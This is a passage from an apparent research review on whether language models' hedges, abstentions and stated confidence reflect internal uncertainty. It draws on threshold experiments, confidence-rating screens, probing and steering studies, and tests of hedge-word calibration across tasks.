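If models chose their thresholds for answering sensibly, they would abstain more as the penalty for mistakes grew. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with a method they call RiskEval. They told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, let them answer or abstain, and asked for their confidence. The questions came from grade-school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

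The models' abstention rates hardly changed when the penalty for a wrong answer increased. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly every question. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, which is correct, since a bigger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

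The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 91%. The scores allow for the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
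| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues applied the formula to the models' stated confidence instead of using the models' own decisions. Scores improved for all ten models, and the researchers conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. This is only partly convincing, because a model that always abstained would score 0, and none of the ten scored higher than that even with the formula. Their stated confidence was also a poor guide on these questions, with a calibration error of at least 0.47 for every model.

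The study also treats stated confidence as the model's real belief, which it acknowledges may be wrong. For example, GPT-5-nano might state 51% while some internal estimate is much higher. Without an independent measure of confidence, RiskEval can show that two behaviours are inconsistent, but not which one misrepresents the model's belief.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift abstention a lot, so someone testing hedges in scenarios can't assume that a model's threshold stays fixed, even if it ignores the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of their training. The prompt stated the threshold directly, and half of the runs added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives average abstention rates on the same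 500 factual questions.

| Stated threshold | Without the "I abstain" line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The line increased abstention by about 70 points, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly reduced it. Other wording changes also had large effects. At a 75% threshold, abstention was 35% with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another.

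With the line in place, abstention had little room to rise above 93%. But the abstention rates of four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions in this format, also changed by no more than 3.4 points.

Moon then checked individual questions. If a model's confidence in an answer is fixed and it declines a question at a threshold of 50%, it must also decline it at 75%. Without the "I abstain" line, the twelve versions broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one broke it on 40%. Either the stated threshold changed the models' confidence, or the models didn't consistently compare their confidence with the threshold.

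In another test, the prompt supplied the probability that the model's answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model, reached 0.46, but when it had to rely on its own confidence, its abstentions still barely changed with the threshold. A model can therefore compare a supplied probability with the threshold to some extent without doing the same with its own confidence.

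Other studies have found that models do adjust. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o and two open models abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold. Gemma 27B hardly reacted to the wording used for the others, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Moon also describes an earlier test in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at high thresholds they still did worse than if they had always abstained. So some models do respond to a threshold, but a researcher can't assume that a given model has followed it, and results from one wording may not hold for another.

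Both versions of a matched pair have the same instructions, which keeps the threshold steadier than in a comparison between prompts or models. The threshold could still move if the new evidence changes the tone of the story. A test result that mentions a tumour might make a model hedge more even though the result makes the diagnosis clearer. Reporting d′ and the criterion for each type of scenario would help show such shifts.

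### Confidence or a cue in the text

A model can respond to exactly the right evidence without estimating its own chance of being right. In the toy story, it only has to count the open boxes and use "must" for one and "may" for two. A correct "may" describes the boxes, as a computed probability would, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model itself is uncertain.

A researcher can separate a model's uncertainty from inconclusive evidence by keeping the evidence conclusive and making the conclusion harder to reach. The FLD problems do this, because the facts settle all of them but some proofs take one step and others take twenty. The models chose "Unknown" more often as the number of steps grew, with a rank correlation of 0.32. This would happen if models abstained when they were more likely to be wrong, but also if long or complicated problems triggered cautious replies.

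Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered 1% of questions. When the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered 93% or more. A request for brevity has no bearing on whether an answer is right, so the model's abstentions can't have depended on its confidence alone.

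In a second comparison, Moon tested whether the training had taught the model to avoid its own mistakes in particular. He trained a copy of OLMo on estimates of which questions a different model would get right. The original was no better than this copy at choosing what to answer, so it had probably learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones it would get wrong itself. When he repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 7B, training on the model's own estimates had a small advantage, but this was a single run.

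The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions without letting it abstain and recorded its token probabilities, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its meaning or how easily one could look up the answer. A rise of 10 points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. In Gemma, the researchers could alter the internal confidence signals directly, and doing so also changed how often the model abstained.

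Abstention was still only weakly linked to confidence. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 64% to 69%. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers very well (an AUROC of 0.90), so if it had abstained where its confidence was lowest, far fewer of the remaining answers should have been wrong. Some of its answers also changed between rounds, and the warning about faulty questions may have led it to abstain for reasons other than low confidence. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the result comes from models that were already willing to abstain.

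### Confidence ratings that hardly vary

Asking a model to rate its confidence, instead of relying on its hedges, works only if the rating can change with the evidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small open models to answer 524 trivia questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly, but on average 91.7% of their ratings were 95 or higher. Two of the models never gave a rating below 50.

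A measure stuck at its maximum shows a ceiling effect. If a model gives 98 for both versions of a matched pair, its confidence may have stayed the same, or it may have fallen without affecting the rating. Recalibrating the ratings afterwards can't show which happened, because any formula would convert both 98s to the same number.

Cacioli therefore proposes screening the ratings before using them, as psychologists do with questionnaires that people may have filled in carelessly. The screen counts ratings of 50 or more as high and the rest as low. It rejects the ratings, in the main, if

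- the model used fewer than three different values
- more than 95% of the ratings are on the same side of 50
- at least 95% of wrong answers have high ratings
- at least half of right answers have low ratings.

All seven models failed. Their ratings carried some information, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.68, but it came from the few answers rated below the maximum.

The screen is strict enough that it would reject a model that varied its ratings sensibly between 60 and 100, or one that was right 98% of the time and gave matching confidence ratings. Researchers who use it need some scenarios that the model gets wrong, and they might reasonably move the dividing line. The results cover only small models with one simple prompt, and Cacioli notes that other work has found more varied ratings in the larger Gemma 3 27B.

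He also tried ten verbal categories, from "no chance" to "almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models. The prompt asked the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above", and many may have done so without first answering the trivia question. If so, the low accuracy reflects another misread instruction and shows little about their confidence.

Even when ratings vary, they can depend on how the researcher asks for them. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. If all three formats measured the same thing, they should have ranked the answers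 in much the same order.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and choice to pass | −0.07 |
| Label and choice to pass | 0.25 |

Before the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues set 0.60 as the lowest acceptable correlation. Of the 15,000 confidence ratings, 13,121 were 90 or above, yet the models declined to answer 26.8% of the questions they had rated that highly. With a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, a model should answer whenever it is more than 2/3 sure, so one that was really 90% sure should never have declined.

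This did not show up in the calibration error. On 842 questions for which the researchers had every measure, stated confidence (taken from the labels and then recalibrated) had an error of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for sampling consistency. Stated confidence had the lower error because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, but sampling consistency was about twice as good at separating the questions the models got right from those they got wrong.

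The same study includes a check for surface cues. A simple classifier given only the words of each question predicted whether the model's repeated answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, it did at least as well as a classifier trained on the model's early hidden states. If the words of a scenario alone predict where a model hedges, a measure of confidence must predict hedging better than those words do to count as the explanation.

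### When a model doesn't hedge

An unhedged answer such as "it's in the blue box" is weak evidence of confidence, for the same reasons. If a wrong answer loses no points, the formula gives a threshold of 0, so answering improves the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. Many tests are scored this way, and a model that learned from similar scoring would guess without saying it was unsure.

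The threshold experiments contain many such answers. Without a scoring rule or an "I abstain" line, the models Moon tested answered 96% of the questions, although they got only 35% to 61% right when required to answer every question. Adding the line alone made them abstain on more than half of the same questions. GPT-5-nano reported about 51% confidence on Humanity's Last Exam and kept answering even when the penalties made answering worthwhile only if it was nearly certain. DeepSeek-R1 rarely abstained on problems with a missing premise, even though nearly all its reasoning traces included doubts about whether it had enough information.

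Researchers can check a plain answer by sampling the model repeatedly to see whether it gives the same answer. Consistent answers don't prove confidence either, since the model may always choose the last box in the list. Changing the order of the boxes would reveal this.

### Controls for each premise

The table applies these controls to a set of matched pairs like the toy story.

| Premise | Control | Result that counts against the premise |
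|---|---|---|
| The model read the story as intended | Ask models and people, in a separate chat, which boxes are still open | The model lists the wrong boxes, or people disagree |
| The evidence caused the change | Offer the same options in every version, and include a neutral edit such as ruling out the basket | The model changes its wording after the neutral edit |
| The threshold stayed the same | Use identical instructions, report d′ and the criterion, and repeat the set with several penalties or wordings | Hedging rises or falls in both versions together, or the model declines a question at a low penalty and answers it at a high one |
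| The model's own estimate changed | Measure confidence without offering a hedge, in at least two formats, and include determinate stories of varying difficulty | The ratings are at the ceiling, the formats disagree, or the words of the story or another model's mistakes predict the hedges equally well |

The comprehension check and the neutral edit should come first, because if a model fails them, the other measurements are hard to interpret. Researchers also need to report how many pairs they excluded. If a model misreads 40 of 100 stories, the other 60 are probably the easier ones, and its hedging on those will look better than on the full set.

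## What measurements inside the model add

The controls described so far compare a model's wording with its other answers or with its token probabilities. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also record its hidden states (activations) at each layer and token. If these contain an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, researchers may be able to find it and test whether it affects the wording.

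### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. To build one for the toy story, a researcher could run a model on several hundred versions, save the activations at the last word of each, and train the classifier to tell stories with one open box from stories with two. If the classifier also works on new stories, the activations contain information about how many boxes are open.

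The model may not use the information that a probe detects. For example, a probe could succeed just by detecting the extra "not" in the determinate stories, even if the model's choice between "must" and "may" doesn't depend on that word.

In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes too. In one common method, steering, they average the activations for each kind of story, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference to the activations for a new story. If the model then writes "may" where it had written "must", something in that difference affects its wording. As a control, the researcher adds random numbers of the same overall size, which shouldn't have this effect.

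Probing and steering can give different results. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used probes to predict the confidence that Gemma 3 27B would state. The probes could predict it from many positions in the prompt, including some where steering had no effect on the stated confidence. A probe alone therefore can't show that a signal causes hedging.

### Twenty features behind "might"

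*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 450 stories like the one about the toy, adapted from Li and colleagues. With reasoning turned off, the model answered in its own words, then in a format that allowed "I don't know", and then gave a confidence score from 1 to 5.

The researchers used a transcoder, which breaks a layer's computation into many "features" that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. They looked for features that were more active in underdetermined stories and also pushed the model towards "might" or "could", and kept the top 20.

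The model stopped hedging when the researchers set these features to zero. Its success rate on the underdetermined stories it had handled correctly fell from 99% to 0%, while removing 20 random features made no difference. Removing the top 20 features for certainty didn't affect its answers to determinate stories either. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model answers firmly by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default.

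They then tripled the strength of the 20 uncertainty features in the underdetermined stories where the model had been too firm.

| Format | Answers that were too firm | Corrected by the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Own words | 34 (14%) | 32 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 82 (27%) | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 (80%) | 1 |

The first row is the least surprising, because the researchers had chosen features that push the model towards "might" and "could". The second row is better evidence of a general signal, because "I don't know" contains neither word. The boost also corrected some errors in the Chinese and Italian versions. The confidence scores hardly changed, but they are hard to interpret because the prompt asked how confident the model was in its answer without having it answer first. A model that was sure the answer couldn't be determined might reasonably give itself a 5.

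The boost may have lowered the threshold for hedging. Mazzaccara and colleagues applied it to the stories the model got wrong and don't report its effect on determinate ones. In a separate test, the boost changed "someone can start a fire" to "someone could start a fire" in an answer about kindling, where no extra doubt was warranted. The features drive hedging in this model, but they could be responding to the number of open boxes rather than to any estimate of whether the answer is right.

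### How a model computes its stated confidence

A model could work out a confidence rating when asked for one, or it could form an estimate while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues tested these two possibilities, mainly on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, Gemma's own answer, a line break and a request to rate the answer. The request ended in a colon, after which Gemma gave its rating. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

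Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This order suggests that the model has an estimate by the line break and retrieves it when it gives the rating. The answers contained no words like "maybe", so the steering effect didn't come just from copying hedges in them.

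The line break might instead store the content of the answer, which would also affect the rating. To check, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from a different question. When they replaced activations from a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence answers didn't have this effect, so the activations must carry some information about confidence itself.

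The researchers also blocked connections between parts of the prompt. Blocking the final colon's direct access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21% with a short prompt but had no effect with a longer one, perhaps because the information reached the colon through the words in between. The line break is therefore one route by which the estimate reaches the colon, and there are probably others.

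Gemma's stated confidence reflected more than token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in its ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. However, the ratings were no better than average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones in this test (AUROC of 0.71 for the ratings and 0.75 for average token probability).

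The researchers found much the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, information about confidence was also spread through the reasoning trace, so disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

### Whether confidence controls abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by some of the same researchers, used steering to test whether confidence also affects the decision to answer. They chose 50 multiple-choice questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly when it could also abstain. In half of them, its chosen answer was much more probable than the abstain option, and in the other half the gap was small. They used the difference in average activations between the two halves as a direction for steering the model on 500 other questions.

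Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without steering. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and strong steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The study attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

That split is less informative than it looks. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option had the highest probability. The study's measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining, so the measure would account for much of the change in abstention whatever the cause. The steering direction has a similar problem. It contrasts questions on which Gemma was more and less inclined to abstain, so it could represent only that inclination and not Gemma's estimate of whether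 it is right.

A cleaner test would be to find the direction on questions without an abstain option and apply it to questions with one. The researchers instead found it on questions with the option, because they wanted the direction to come from the setting in which Gemma makes the decision. Their earlier finding that confidence measured without an abstain option predicts later abstention avoids the problem, but it is a correlation. Together, the two results make it likely that confidence helps control abstention, but they don't show how much.

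The signal that controls abstention may also differ from the one that controls stated confidence. Steering Gemma just before it answered changed how often it abstained, but in the trivia study, steering at the corresponding point had no effect on its later confidence rating. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, researchers who find what controls a model's ratings can't assume that the same signal controls its hedges.

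### How wording affects internal readings

A change in wording can alter a model's activations even when the evidence stays the same. Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026) found this while checking their own results in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*. They studied Qwen3.5-4B with the "Jacobian lens", which translates middle-layer activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce. At each layer, they summed the probabilities of supporting words such as "true", refuting words such as "false", and hedging words such as "maybe".

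The prompts were of three kinds, with 20 of each. In the first, an authoritative source stated a true fact, a weaker source denied it, and the prompt stopped mid-sentence at "Therefore, the claim that ... is". In the second, the user expressed belief in a common myth, and the prompt stopped at "the answer to whether ... is". The third kind contained plain factual sentences for comparison, such as one about the currency of a country shaped like a boot.

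The first experiment produced three striking patterns. The researchers then repeated it with matched templates and let the model finish its sentences.

| Apparent signature | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting sources made refuting words 3.3 to 4.7 orders of magnitude more probable | Same template, but the second source agrees | A rise of 2.4 to 3.5 orders without any conflict |
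| False beliefs made hedging words much more probable | Same template with true beliefs | No detectable difference |
| Refuting words faded before the last layer, as if the model were suppressing a verdict | Let the model continue writing | It stated a verdict in 17 of 20 cases |

None of the three findings held in its original form. The effects had looked enormous because they were reported in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but most of them came from the grammar of the prompts. A sentence that begins "the claim that" is likely to end with "true" or "false", while one about a currency is likely to end with the name of a currency. The layer analysis of "Unknown" answers may partly reflect a similar effect, since listing a word as an option makes the model more likely to produce it.

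What did survive was the balance between refuting and supporting words:

B = log₁₀(probability of refuting words) − log₁₀(probability of supporting words)

If a template makes both supporting and refuting words more probable, the effect largely cancels out of B. With identical templates, B at layer 24 averaged +1.42 when the sources disagreed, meaning that refuting words were typically about 26 times as probable as supporting ones. It averaged −1.63 when the sources agreed, meaning that supporting words were typically about 43 times as probable as refuting ones. The sign of B correctly identified 18 of the 20 conflicts and 17 of the 20 agreements. B also leaned slightly more towards refutation for myths than for true beliefs.

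Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues conclude that the balance, B, tracks the evidence, but it may only track the last source. The model often called true claims false because the weaker source, which came last, had denied them. A reader who weighed both sources would lean towards the authoritative one or be unsure. B also doesn't measure doubt, and the one apparent signature that involved hedging words disappeared. The study covers one small model, and because it includes no interventions, it can't show whether B affects the model's answers.

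### Beliefs in strategic games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared models' internal and stated beliefs as evidence accumulated. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played three kinds of game with hidden information. In one version of the simplest game, the opponent is one of two types, and each type chooses between actions A and B with its own fixed probabilities. Just before each of the model's moves, a probe predicted the opponent's type from the model's activations, and the researchers treated this prediction as the "internal belief". They also asked the model to state the opponent's type in words.

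Bayes' rule determines how much each of the opponent's moves should change the odds:

log(new odds on type 1) − log(old odds on type 1) = log(probability of the move for type 1 / probability of the move for type 2)

Suppose type 1 plays A 80% of the time and type 2 plays it 40% of the time. Each A should then double the odds on type 1, so two A's should raise its probability from 50% to 67% and then to 80%. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the changes in each kind of belief and the changes Bayes' rule requires.

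In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, but both got worse as the games went on. The correlation for internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the simplest games and by turn 3 of the other two, a form of poker and a word game. In Llama, the changes in internal belief were about the right size at first but were later too small.

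A probe could work out the opponent's type itself from a copy of the moves stored in the activations. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor directly on the information in the prompt, and it identified the type little better than chance. The model must therefore have done some of the inference. Changing the order and framing of the prompt didn't alter the main results, so they are less likely to be caused by the prompt template.

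The comparison still favours the probe, because the probe learns from hundreds of games labelled with the right answer, while the model states its belief without such training. Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of the five main comparisons. The exception was the secret word in the word game, where the researchers used a readout that they hadn't trained on labelled examples. They attribute this to the limits of that readout, but the result is also consistent with training accounting for part of the probe's advantage.

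The models made limited use of the beliefs the probes found. Steering along the probe's direction changed play in the expected way in about 70% of trials in the simplest games, where chance is 50%, and had roughly no effect on gpt-oss in poker. The best response to the internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of the simplest games. These models had to reply with only a letter, so they might use their beliefs better if they could reason first.

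### Poor reporting or unused information

When a probe predicts correctness better than the model's stated confidence does, the model may have an internal confidence signal that its stated confidence reflects poorly. Alternatively, the probe may be detecting information about correctness that the model never uses as confidence.

Cacioli, who takes the first view, tested Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). His best probe separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.837, while the model's stated confidence was near the maximum and reached only 0.554. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) adds causal evidence that small groups of components inflate stated confidence. Intervening on a few of them substantially improved calibration.

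Measurements inside a model can also reflect evidence that doesn't show up in its writing. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed news articles from the prompts of a model trained to forecast events. After the removals, changes in the probe's readings had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the model's behaviour, compared with 0.22 for changes in its reasoning trace.

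On the second view, it is unsurprising that a probe works well, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to share features, such as obscure names, that a classifier trained on an answer key can learn to detect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are nearly at right angles, so pushing the activations along one hardly moves them along the other. Steering along the direction for stated confidence did change the confidence the model reported.

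*Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports an unexpected result in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which doesn't write strictly from left to right. Steering the model along a probe's direction for "correct" made it endorse its own answer less, without changing its accuracy. Endorsement should have risen if the probe had found the model's confidence. In Gemma 27B, correctness information beyond token probability and stated confidence predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC 0.51). However, there was little such information to find, because the activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

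Cacioli's planned attempt to train a model to report its confidence better failed because he had kept only questions the model usually got right, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. When he included the other questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.774, while training on shuffled confidence values left it at chance. This improvement doesn't show whether the training gave the model access to a signal it already had or taught it to recognise hard questions, as a probe does. The training also made the ratings almost all 5% or 95% and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

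The first view would gain support if steering a model along a correctness probe's direction changed how much it hedged in the expected way, without changing its answer, on scenarios unlike those used to train the probe. It would also gain support if low internal readings predicted other cautious behaviour, such as checking an answer, when the model stated maximum confidence. The second view would gain support if steering had no effect on hedging or shifted it in the wrong direction, or if a classifier that saw only the words of the question predicted errors as well as the probe did.

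Researchers could also test the 20 features from the box stories on determinate stories of varying difficulty. If the features stay inactive throughout, they probably respond to how many boxes seem possible. If they become active when the model is about to make a mistake, even among stories with equally long and complicated wording, they are more likely to represent the model's own doubt.

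## Whether scenario results hold in ordinary use

A model that uses "must" and "may" correctly in every version of the toy story might still make mistakes when someone rewords the story, or use those words less reliably in questions about medicine or law. It might also answer quite differently when someone asks where to look for a lost passport. Researchers have to test these cases separately, because a result that holds under a new wording may not hold on a new task.

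### When only the wording changes

Rewording a prompt seems to have little effect on stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reworded prompts for four sets of factual questions. Its robustness score for stated confidence averaged 0.986 when the request for an answer changed and 0.913 when the request for a confidence rating changed. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also found that ordinary paraphrases made little difference, but that the order of the evidence could matter. Researchers who write toy stories should therefore shuffle the order in which the stories rule out boxes.

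Abstention is less stable, as Moon found by paraphrasing a threshold rule. Changing the answer options can also reduce the difference between models' answers to matched stories. *MuSeToM* (2026) asked models whether an event had changed a character's belief. Adding an "uncertain" option lowered "yes" answers from 76.7% to 59.2% when the belief had changed, but only from 41.7% to 35.0% in similar stories where it hadn't.

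### Whether "likely" keeps its meaning

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers containing the same confidence marker, such as "fairly certain", are equally accurate on different tasks. They gave seven models from 2024 seven question sets on subjects including general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law, and told the models to include one marker in each answer. They defined a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that were right. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers and 150 are right, the marker's confidence is 75%.

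They calculated these figures on one part of a question set and used them to predict accuracy on other questions. The average calibration error was 8 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 18 points on questions from a different set. Asking the models for a number gave an error of 17 points, so a phrase's accuracy on one task poorly predicted its accuracy on another.

The order of the phrases also changed between question sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. Small samples don't explain this, because the correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues counted only phrases that occurred at least 100 times. By contrast, rewording the prompt in five ways hardly changed the results for the two models they checked.

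This can mislead a researcher. Suppose a model's "likely" answers are right 85% of the time in invented scenarios and 60% of the time on medical questions. A user gains 1 point by acting on a right answer and loses 4 by acting on a wrong one.

| Conclusion about "likely" | Scenarios, 85% right | Medical questions, 60% right |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from acting on the answer | 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = +0.25 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 4 = −1.00 |
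| Compared with a table that puts "likely" at 55% to 70% | Underconfident | About right |

If the researcher relied only on the scenarios, they would tell users to act on "likely" answers and tell developers that the model is underconfident. Both would be wrong for the medical questions.

The researcher could still be right that "likely" signals less confidence than a plain answer. If plain answers are right 95% of the time in the scenarios and 75% of the time on the medical questions, hedged answers are less likely to be right than plain ones in both settings. If plain answers to the medical questions are right only 60% of the time, the same as hedged ones, users learn nothing from the hedge there.

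In the experiments, answers that used a given confidence phrase, such as "likely", tended to be correct more often on question sets where the model was more accurate overall (an average correlation of 0.76). This would happen if the model used "likely" about as often on hard questions as on easy ones.

A model could also use a phrase consistently for the same level of internal confidence even if the accuracy of its answers with that phrase changes. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* therefore compares phrases with sampling consistency instead of accuracy. It assigns each phrase the average consistency of the sentences that contain it, then uses seven measures to check how stable and distinct these values are. The tests covered 13 models and 11 question sets. The results for three of the models follow.

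| What the measure checks | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on new questions from the same set | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Average error on questions from another set | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Variation in one phrase's value between sets | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Variation between phrases within a set | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Correlation between sets in the ranking of phrases | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
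| Correlation between a phrase's value and accuracy on the set | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Correlation between a phrase's value and cMFG on the set | −0.21 | −0.49 | −0.11 |

The two rows on variation give the standard deviation divided by the mean.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest errors, but its answers have nearly the same consistency whichever phrase it uses. This makes the consistency for each phrase easy to predict, but it also means the phrases do little to identify the less consistent answers. A model that picked its phrases at random could get similar errors if the question sets were about equally hard.

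The models distinguish hedging from not hedging more reliably than they distinguish one hedge from another. Most models' rankings look fairly stable in the new study, which seems to contradict the earlier one, but the new study counts the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it fell notably for most of the other models.

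That gives fairly good support to tests like the toy story, which mainly depend on whether a model hedges at all. It counts against conclusions that depend on "probably" expressing more confidence than "possibly". Models in the study were also told to hedge when they were uncertain, so the results don't show how often they would hedge without that instruction.

Hedging may also rely on the same mechanism in stories and elsewhere, since the features that Mazzaccara and colleagues found in box stories changed how certain Qwen3-4B sounded about everyday events.

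### The same numbers in different settings

A change of topic can affect a model's wording even when the numbers stay the same. To test this, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, asked nine models to describe another program's forecast. Each prompt listed 100 estimates of a probability. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The forecasts were about floods, cancer, a severe drug reaction, a bet, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights.

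The main score, called calibration, is closer to a test of ordering. It checks whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers and takes off points for phrases the model never uses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were.

The low score for certainty is partly due to how Cerda-Mardini and colleagues defined certainty. They generated the estimates from a formula with a setting for the amount of imagined past data, and treated a higher setting as more certainty. But the spread of the estimates also depends on how likely the event is. With a setting of 50 and a most likely value of 5%, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 4.0 points for a setting of 150 and a most likely value of 45%. A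 model that judged certainty by spread would reasonably rate the first forecast as more certain and lose points for it. When the researchers scored certainty by spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

The topic changed the scores of most models, but in no consistent direction. High stakes didn't reliably raise or lower scores, and it made no clear difference whether the event affected one person or many. GPT-5.4's scores hardly changed with the topic. For the other models, a researcher can't estimate scores in medical scenarios by adjusting the scores from a story about toys by a fixed amount.

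This is still a constructed test with a fixed list of phrases, and it concerns uncertainty in someone else's forecast rather than a model's uncertainty about its own answers.

### Hedging that nobody asked for

Ordinary users don't usually tell a model to hedge or give it a list of phrases. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use by asking five open models 142 factual questions with only an instruction to answer accurately and concisely. They also asked a version of each question with the main subject removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

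When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest and got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to the shortened questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedging was a weak signal of error, with an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

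The 75.3% figure is probably too high under the definition of a hedge used for the toy story, because Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements in a middle category. An answer such as "likely the Apache" therefore counts as unhedged. The instruction to be concise may also have discouraged hedging.

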